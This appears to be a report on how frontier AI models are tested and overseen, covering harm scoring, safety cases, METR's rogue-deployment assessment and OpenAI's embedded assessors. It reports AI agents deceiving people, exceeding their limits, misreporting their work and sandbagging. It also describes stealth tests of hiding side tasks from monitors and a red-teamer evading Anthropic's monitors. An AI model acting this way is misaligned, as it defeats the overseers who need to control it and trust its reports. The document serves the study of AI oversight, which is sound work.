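Calculating expected harm also means treating equal steps on the severity scale as equally bad. On the judge's scale, an answer at textbook level in all four parts would score 40, and a fully operational answer would score 100. Someone who worries about weapons may think the second is far more than two and a half times as bad.

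Among the real models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek V4-Pro have nearly the same expected harm, at 69.6 and 69.0. GPT-3.5 answered every question with milder content, while V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers but gave more severe content in the rest.

How empty replies are counted can also change a model's rank considerably. If they count as safe, Claude Opus 4.8 has the third-lowest expected harm of the twelve models, at 63.9. Jin and colleagues calculate that if the filter were removed and Opus 4.8 answered those questions with its usual severity, it would have the highest, at 77.2. A single score wouldn't show readers which assumption was used.

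### How accurate are the entries?

Three experts in chemical and biological safety marked 50 of the defence conversations and 50 of the harmful answers without seeing the judge's marks. The experts agreed closely with one another, but the judge gave marks 23.8 points higher than theirs on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm.

These errors have opposite effects, since a higher defence score makes a model look safer and a higher harm score makes it look more dangerous. Adding the scores together wouldn't reliably cancel the errors, because their size also varies with the content of the conversation. The judge's defence marks were typically 3.5 points above the experts' in conversations that most of the experts considered safe, but 46 points above in those they considered unsafe, where the model had defended worst.

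The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to compare models rather than to measure absolute risk. The harm comparisons need extra caution because the judge is itself a GPT model and scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the average of five other judges. For other model families, the difference was only 1.4 to 2.6 points.

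The profile also doesn't cover models that act autonomously over long periods, cooperation between AI systems, or physical work in a laboratory. It has no entry for deception or evaluation awareness either, so a model that deliberately answered questions wrongly would appear to know less. A developer could have good results in every entry and still know very little about whether its model would misbehave when nobody was trying to misuse it.

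### Results before and after safeguards

An earlier proposal uses a simpler, two-part profile. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue that companies should test a model both with and without its safeguards. The test without safeguards estimates what an attacker could get by stealing the model or breaking its protections.

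They found that companies seldom reported results from both before and after safeguards were added. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model, while Anthropic had focused on results before safeguards and Google on results after them.

The two results together suggest different actions:

| | Model usually refuses | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Little dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, perhaps even with open weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable version |
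| **Dangerous ability** | May be safe as an online service if the developer protects the weights and restricts access | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing, so a developer that publishes them has to rely mainly on the result from testing the model before safeguards are added.

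In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tried the method on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions mild enough that the released models would answer them. They then turned some of the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests. They applied limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance to the results and stress that both are arbitrary.

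| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests | Reading under these limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | May be safe as a controlled service |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Lower risk |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Lower risk |

GPT-4o and o1 look alike on the first test, and o1 and Gemini look alike on the second, so both results are needed to tell the three models apart. But 39 requests is a small sample. If a model complied with six of them, or about 15%, the 95% interval would run from roughly 7% to 30%, so its true rate could be above the limit.

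The release decision also depends on the chosen limit, even when the test results stay the same. If Bowen and colleagues raise the acceptable accuracy from 60% to 80%, all four models might be suitable for release, and GPT-4o's high compliance becomes a warning about future models instead of a reason to delay GPT-4o.

Reporting results before and after safeguards would also help with the empty replies from the Claude models. Outside researchers could only calculate how good or bad the hidden answers might be, but Anthropic could run the same 298 scenarios with the filter switched off. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies could give sensitive results to a government institute, which would publish a summary. They acknowledge that their proposal mainly concerns misuse and doesn't address models that deceive their testers.

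### Who does the weighing?

The main objection to a profile is that it leaves the reader to weigh the results against each other, which is the hardest part. An official who has to approve one of two models needs to know which is safer, and may not be able to tell from four separate numbers.

This problem is common among the twelve models. They form 66 pairs, and in only eight does one model do at least as well as the other on all four measures: knowledge (averaged across biology and chemistry), defence, answers withheld and severity. In the other 58, somebody has to decide, for instance, whether stronger defence makes up for greater knowledge. If the researchers don't supply weights, each reader will apply their own, perhaps without saying so.

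One reply is that many decisions don't require a ranking. A regulator or developer can set a threshold for each result in the profile, much as developers already do for dangerous capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice similarly requires companies to decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

The threshold for one result in a profile can depend on another result. A regulator might require a high defence score only from models with a lot of dangerous knowledge, which is how the two-part profile works. This accounts for how the results interact without converting knowledge and defence into the same unit.

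*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) combines a profile with vetoes. It rates a system from 0 to 4 in eight areas. If the system takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases, its safety rating is 0 whatever its other safety results. Users can calculate a weighted total for a particular decision, but they must declare and justify the weights before seeing the scores. The researchers haven't yet tested the framework in practice.

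Thresholds still require judgement, because someone has to choose between 60% and 80%. They also pass a model that is just inside every limit and fail one that does very well on three entries but narrowly misses the limit on the fourth. However, a regulator can debate and publish each limit before anyone knows which models it will block. A total score is harder to debate because people have to agree on how much each entry counts relative to the others.

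Like any safeguard result, a threshold should also specify the attacker. A defence score of 90 against a beginner with five messages doesn't show that the model would withstand a well-funded team with several months. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

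Deciding whether a model meets a threshold requires more accurate scores than ranking models does. If a judge gave every model 20 points too many, the ranking would stay the same but some models would wrongly pass. In the expert comparison, the judge's average defence mark for 50 conversations was 82.5, while the experts' average for the same conversations was 58.7. A regulator that required an average of 70 would approve the result using the judge's marks but reject it using the experts'. Jin and colleagues' current scores are therefore more suitable for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe enough to release.

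## Can separate tests support one safety argument?

Separate tests can support one safety argument if the people making the argument state which claim each result supports and how the claims fit together. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

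A safety case leaves the tests separate, so nobody has to convert their results to a common unit. Its writers start with a top claim, such as "this model can't cause severe harm", and divide it into smaller claims until they have evidence relevant to each one. They should also state which findings would defeat each claim, because otherwise they could explain away almost any result.

How the claims are combined matters as much as the evidence. If the top claim needs every smaller claim to be true, one false claim is enough to defeat it. If any one of several claims would be enough to support it, the others act as backups. Google DeepMind's argument that its models couldn't scheme combines claims in both ways.

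### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

Scheming means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the model's developer doesn't endorse. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the top 5% of people.
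2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, even if it were misaligned.

The need for awareness is fairly intuitive, since a model has to understand its circumstances to choose a strategy that works in them. The argument for needing exceptional stealth rests on a comparison with employees. Measures such as code review and security monitoring have stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If developers supervise AI models at least as closely, and the models resemble people in the relevant ways, a model would need similar skill to escape notice.

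Scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness, so the researchers only have to show that a model lacks one of them. They ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness on seven models from 2024 and 2025, generally with 50 attempts per test.

Each stealth test gives a monitored model an official task and a secret side task. The researchers tell the model to pursue the secret task, so the tests measure ability rather than inclination. The monitors can't read the model's chain of thought, because the argument is supposed to hold without that protection.

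| What the stealth test measures | Best result by a model | Comparison with people | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing a harmful act while working as an email assistant | 65 out of 100 (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | The best of five people averaged 76 | None |
| Influencing a person's hiring decision without arousing suspicion | 45% success (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | People managed 32% | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
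| Judging how closely a workplace enforces its rules | 49% of the maximum score (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | Close to the five people tested | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Getting prohibited information past an imperfect monitor | 15.5% success (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 18 people managed 56% | None |
| Recognising which messages a monitor covers | 35% success (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Close to the seven people tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

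Phuong and colleagues write that models passed two of the five tests, but their detailed results also show Deep Think passing the workplace rules test. The difference doesn't affect the verdict, because no single model passed more than two.

In the awareness tests, the model works as an agent on a simulated computer with a limitation that nobody has explained to it, such as a tool it needs being switched off. The agent has to discover the limitation and deal with it to finish its task. Deep Think passed three of the eleven tests, more than any other model. On four of the tests, every model failed every attempt.

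The researchers use a rule to turn these results into a yes-or-no decision. A model passes an awareness test if it succeeds more than 20% of the time, and it passes a stealth test if it beats the better half of the people who tried it. The argument holds as long as the model passes fewer than nine awareness tests or fewer than four stealth tests. A model that passed all five stealth tests and eight awareness tests would therefore still count as unable to scheme.

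The researchers call the exact limits somewhat arbitrary, but their conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If success in 10% of attempts were enough to pass an awareness test, the best model would have passed four tests instead of three.

### The comparison with employees

The comparison with employees is probably the weakest step, and one of the stealth tests gives a reason to doubt it. Participants who made the hiring decision alone or with an honest assistant chose the right candidate 97% of the time. Those with a secretly hostile assistant chose the wrong one 35% to 56% of the time. AI assistants caused more wrong choices than human ones, though the gap could be due to chance. But when the researchers slowed down Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, its success rate fell by eight percentage points, which accounts for most of its lead over people.

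The models seem to have benefited from speed rather than unusual cunning. If so, a model with ordinary stealth could do more damage than a person with the same stealth, and the top 5% of people would be the wrong standard. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that differences between AI models and people could make their estimate wrong.

The number of agents also matters, because no employee can call on hundreds of identical colleagues. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Models can also cause harm without concealment if it happens before anyone reacts. The models that broke into real companies during Irregular's tests treated their environment as a simulation and had no reason to hide from their overseers. Those incidents didn't involve scheming, and the damage was far below the level DeepMind has in mind, but they show that an argument about stealth covers only one route to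 harm.

The human comparison groups were also very small. Five people chosen at random have only a 23% chance of including anyone from the top 5%, so the researchers compare models with the average of the better half of the participants. That standard is easier for a model to beat, which makes the argument more cautious, but an average of two or three people can be very inaccurate.

The awareness results have a different limitation. When the researchers told agents about the relevant settings, the agents succeeded far more often. Phuong and colleagues take this as confirmation that lack of awareness was the main obstacle. But an agent could overcome that obstacle by reading documentation, as agents in real workplaces often do.

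Finally, both sets of tests are vulnerable to sandbagging, because the researchers took no measures against it. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that scheming doesn't require both abilities, a 10% chance that the stealth results are misleading and a 20% chance that the awareness results are. If these errors are independent, the argument has about a 7% chance of being unsound. If the stealth results are misleading only when the awareness results are too, that chance rises to 14.5%. Better tests could reduce either figure, but not below the 5% chance that the initial premise is false.

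None of the seven models is recent. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed when told to. OpenAI used different tests, so its results don't show that Astra would pass four of DeepMind's five. But an argument from inability would be much harder to make for a model with these abilities.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how developers could use evaluations to argue that scheming is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Phuong and colleagues describe three levels of argument, the first being that the model is unable to scheme. A developer whose model can scheme would have to argue instead that its controls would prevent harm, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it. Anthropic has also sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose ability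 to sandbag or undermine monitoring can't be ruled out.

### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows how evaluators can assess AI models when they can no longer safely assume that the models lack dangerous capabilities. METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between mid-February and mid-March. It wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

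METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and to private information about how the company used and monitored them. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get past the safeguards). These are close to the three factors that Huang and colleagues multiply, but METR combined them by reasoning instead of computing a score.

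METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings under each heading:

| Heading | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information on how companies use agents | Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent |
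| Motive | Incidents from system cards, private company reports and METR's own tests; the incentives that training creates | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity | Information about monitoring, experiments on models' reasoning and a test of Anthropic's monitors from the inside | Monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and a skilled person could disable or fool them |

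METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

No single type of test could have shown that a small rogue deployment was plausible. Capability tests showed that agents could do the necessary work but gave no reason to think they would. The incidents showed that agents sometimes exceed their limits but did not show whether the safeguards would stop a more serious attempt. The monitoring tests found gaps, but these would matter little if agents were unable or disinclined to exploit them.

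The upper limit on the risk depends more on capability, since METR says the agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust. Even so, METR had to compare the agents' skills with a company's ability to find and stop them.

The test of Anthropic's monitors shows how one result can change the meaning of another. A METR researcher worked inside the company for several weeks, playing a hostile AI model, and got past the monitors with modest effort. Taken alone, this suggests monitoring offered little protection. But the monitors didn't cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had. The most advanced models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so they had no private equivalent of those notes. They were also less stealthy than the researcher. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very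 hard to get past the monitors.

METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks and artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on what agents had done during real work and difficult tests. A safety argument has a practical advantage here over a merged test suite, which has no obvious place for an incident report or information about how a company trains its models. However, outsiders can't check every step, because the companies could redact private details.

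### An argument before training begins

After the security incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before they start training a frontier model. Its guidelines of 29 September apply to the reinforcement learning stage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

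A safety case for training needs different evidence from one for release, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers have to rely on earlier models, checks of the training environment and plans for monitoring the new model as it learns. OpenAI recommends reviewing training data for tasks that reward cheating, and using checkpoints from other frontier training runs to attack the sandbox and find its gaps. It also recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress.

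Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. An urgent safety alert would automatically pause the run if nobody acknowledged it in time.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that they would add up to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries that listing risks one by one can miss those nobody thought of. He also wants developers to record a misalignment incident whenever a model attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it.

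His second suggestion would make the evidence clearer. If a model tries to escape and the sandbox holds, that is evidence that containment works but also evidence that the model is not aligned. A developer who records only successful escapes would see the evidence for containment and miss the evidence against alignment.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that defeating a claim can take much less evidence than supporting it. The company told the Wall Street Journal that the model had been less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and tended to proceed without asking permission. Good results on capability or containment wouldn't have made up for this, because a public release depends on the model behaving acceptably in ordinary use.

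By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches outside users. The safety argument changes at each stage. During research, when the model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access. After deployment, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A poor result on a deception test could therefore be tolerable during research but a reason to stop a release.

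### Claims that outsiders can test

A safety case divided into specific claims also gives outside evaluators something definite to check. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model won't be enough to assess scheming. It wants outsiders to examine all of training, including intermediate checkpoints and the developer's response to warning signs, or at least to verify the developer's safety claims.

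Apollo is now trying a version of this at OpenAI, with a team of six over four months. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, it will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developer.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing don't lead models to do so.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
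- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim needs different evidence, from training data to records of internal use. A single clear case of attempted subversion inside OpenAI would disprove the third claim, but it couldn't be proved by any number of records showing no attempts. The claims also depend on one another. If models could plan subversion without revealing it in their reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts would be much less reassuring. Apollo therefore needs good evidence that such planning would be detected before it can rely on the internal records.

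Another evaluator, Transluce, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, rather than the model itself. This matters because a developer could report every result honestly and still have chosen tests that were unlikely to find a problem.

The quality of these assessments is limited by how much access evaluators have. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo Research may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI. Apollo's findings would not reflect an attempt at subversion outside those limits. Apollo has warned that without deeper access, including to models' internal workings, outsiders may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control.

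### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Some of the weakest parts of a safety case may not appear in it at all. A test result supports a conclusion about real-world safety only with the help of further assumptions, and authors can easily leave these out because they seem obvious. Developers should declare them and justify each one. The table does this for DeepMind's argument:

| Assumption | How it enters DeepMind's argument | A finding that would defeat it |
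|---|---|---|
| The authors have considered every important route to harm | Severe harm is supposed to require both awareness and stealth | A model causes severe harm without hiding what it does |
| A model that fails the test would fail at the real task | The tests are easier than real scheming | A model fails the tests but manages something comparable in real use |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | The researchers wrote prompts to suit Gemini and reused them for other models | Better prompts or extra training raise the scores sharply |
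| The result will still apply to the next model | The argument covers a model's immediate successors | A successor passes many more tests |

DeepMind's own results raise some doubt about the last of these. On the test of concealing a harmful act, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 65. The improvement wasn't general, since Deep Think did worse than Pro on two of the other stealth tests, but ability can clearly change a lot within one generation of models.

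Assumptions about test coverage have already failed in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that entered limited internal use and then failed in ways the existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring some access. If a safety case had stated the assumption that the tests covered the failures to expect in long tasks, reviewers would at least have known to question it.

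An assumption can be false even when it is stated openly, and some are very hard to justify. For example, no experiment can show that researchers have thought of every route to harm. They can only look for more routes, invite critics to do the same, and limit the damage an unexpected one could do.

### Objections to safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. They choose the claims, the tests and the results to emphasise, and a persuasive document can hide a weak search for problems. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by calling for written dissents and giving several managers a veto, but those managers all work for the company that wants to train the model.

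Outside testing is a better answer, especially if the outsiders can choose their own tests. Publishing the tests also helps. DeepMind has released its sixteen tests, so anyone with access to a newer model can check whether the argument still holds for it. UK AISI considers independent testing a valuable way to verify developers' claims but thinks the science is too young for outsiders to certify a system as safe.

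One weak premise can also make the whole argument fail. If a case needs ten premises, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Phuong and colleagues recognise that their case relies heavily on a simple argument and a small amount of evidence. They would like to move to cases that use more evidence and depend less on each piece.

That would help if the extra evidence had different weaknesses. Two independent arguments that were each 60% likely to be sound would give an 84% chance that at least one was. But the second argument would add much less if both assumed that the model hadn't recognised the tests. Other ways of combining results also have weak premises. Multiplying motive, capability and evasion assumes that harm requires all three, just as DeepMind's case assumes that scheming requires stealth and awareness. In a safety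 case, critics can at least find and challenge such an assumption.

The hardest objection to answer is that different people can weigh the same evidence differently. METR's conclusion depends on the word "plausibly", which one reader might take to mean a 5% chance and another 50%. DeepMind's rule avoids this because anyone who counts the passes will reach the same verdict. But much of the judgement then goes into choosing the limits, and the researchers admit the limits are partly arbitrary.

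Assessors could make their weighing of the evidence easier to reproduce by giving a probability range for each main claim. They could also ask a second team to weigh the same evidence before seeing the first team's conclusion. If the teams disagreed, the structure of the case would help them find out why. Thezvi's dispute with Anthropic over AI research was a little like this, because he could challenge one specific judgement, that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace of development, with METR's estimate.

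METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment in late 2026 and expects rogue deployments to become harder to stop as capabilities advance. If it keeps the same three headings, readers can see whether a change in its conclusion comes from more capable agents, worse behaviour or weaker monitoring.

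## Who is answerable when the tests are divided or combined?

Evaluating a model before release involves three duties: running each test, judging what all the results mean together, and deciding whether to release the model. The developer nearly always makes the final decision. It can keep the other two duties, divide them among several outside evaluators, or give both to one. Each arrangement makes a different duty easier to neglect.

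### Three duties that can come apart

The release of GPT-5.5 shows how one organization can find a fault in a model while another judges whether it has been fixed. After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that external testers in its own campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that UK AISI couldn't properly test that final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fault was fixed.

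This fits the role OpenAI usually gives outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. An evaluator can do that well without judging whether the whole product is safe.

When several evaluators share the work, a risk can fall outside everyone's remit. Suppose one team finds that a model sometimes lies about its work, and another finds that the company's monitors rely partly on the model's own reports. Each finding might seem tolerable alone, but together they mean the monitors may be checking false information, and neither team is responsible for reporting this.

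Small doubts also add up across evaluators, as they do across the premises of a safety case. If four evaluators each test a model for a different risk, each is 95% confident that the model doesn't pose that risk, and their errors are independent, a manager who reads all four reports should be only about 81% confident that the model poses none of the four risks.

A single evaluator is better placed to make these connections, but its mistakes may go unnoticed. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers investigated OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt,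 wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A second team with the same records might have caught errors that the first missed.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four organisations whose staff would work as embedded assessors, meaning that they examine the company from the inside. The table summarises their remits:

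| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
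| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, results, safety case documents and researchers | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems, on terms that remain vague | Mainly findings for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

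Within its narrow remit, METR can set its own priorities, change its searches as it learns more, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, as part of the plan. But OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes, says the two organisations had not yet agreed on the scope of that assessment.

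None of the four remits includes a joint conclusion. Thezvi also notes that nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The remits focus on alignment and monitoring, so biological and cyber misuse are left to other testers. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, which suggests that its own staff will have to work out how the findings fit together.

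Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how OpenAI uses test results when it decides whether to release a model. This may bring Transluce closer to examining the final decision, but it would still not be making an overall judgement of its own.

The four remits also depend on one another. For example, Apollo relies partly on OpenAI's records of flagged behaviour, and METR may find out how often the monitors behind those records fail. Apollo could use METR's findings only if the confidentiality terms allowed the two to share evidence, or if METR published in time.

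### What the assessors can see and say

Critics argue that this access is far from what Altman promised. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers staff interviews important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

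Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could easily discourage an employee who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an employee told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor. If OpenAI wouldn't confirm this and Apollo had no other evidence, Apollo could report that it couldn't settle a question about monitoring, but not what the employee had said.

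Apollo has some protection against selective disclosure. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but according to Infobae, OpenAI agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Such explanations help readers judge how much weight to give the conclusions, though they can't replace missing evidence.

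OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It says assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can obtain official statements about what they learn informally. The headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also include dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A fair process for disputes would matter a great deal because OpenAI is both the subject of the assessment and the source of nearly all the evidence.

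Relations between Apollo and OpenAI seem to have become more difficult since the announcement. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might be unable to answer its main questions. It quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". This is a single news report, so its details are uncertain, but the complaint is consistent with the limits Apollo described in November, when it called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

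The assessors also vary in independence. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Apollo has previously published research with OpenAI on preventing scheming. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but it also means Apollo will be assessing a past collaborator.

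Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. The terms of the agreements support this criticism well, although Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different access can be sensible when the tasks differ. The problem is that OpenAI can narrow each task separately, and no assessor has the right to investigate what the others leave out.

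### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has given one evaluator, METR, a much broader role. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

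METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. METR can therefore report whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, the task that none of OpenAI's four agreements includes.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterward.

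The arrangement combines a broad assessor with specialists, but gives the specialists less power to speak publicly. Suppose SecureBio found a serious flaw in the biology chapter and Anthropic refused to let it publish. METR might hear about the flaw from inside the company and report it, but only if METR had enough biological expertise to recognise its importance. SecureBio's readers would have no way of knowing that anything was missing.

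UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside large banks. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because Anthropic chose METR and a bank doesn't choose its regulator. METR also lacks a bank regulator's legal powers to enforce its findings, so it has to rely on publicity and on Anthropic's willingness to act.

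METR's growing role creates another risk. It has assessed four companies in its own pilot, works inside Anthropic, and is now examining OpenAI's largest training run. This lets METR apply what it learns at one company to another, where confidentiality allows. But if its methods miss a problem, several developers could receive the same false reassurance, much as one contractor's mistake affected four developers' cyber tests.

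### What readers couldn't see in METR's pilot

METR says it did not design its four-company pilot assessment to provide "robust accountability". The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell from the four names in the report whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

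The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR explicitly disclosed redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main points. Readers cannot check whether they would agree with METR about which redactions were relevant.

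METR was also under subtler pressure to maintain good relations with the companies, which affected its decision to offer a silent exit and made it less willing to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a broad assessor that depends on voluntary access may have reason to be cautious throughout its report, whereas a problem with one specialist affects only that specialist's area.

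The terms didn't improve steadily after the pilot. METR published the four-company report in May without needing the companies' approval. In June, its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was again subject to a non-disclosure agreement, and METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Readers therefore need to know the terms of each assessment to judge how independent its report is, because the evaluator's reputation for independence isn't enough.

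METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise, covering August to October 2026. It also gives separate guidance on whether a developer can control its internal agents and on how much AI is accelerating research. Repeating the exercise makes changes easier to notice, but only if companies can't quietly drop out when the results become less favourable.

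### The case for several organisations

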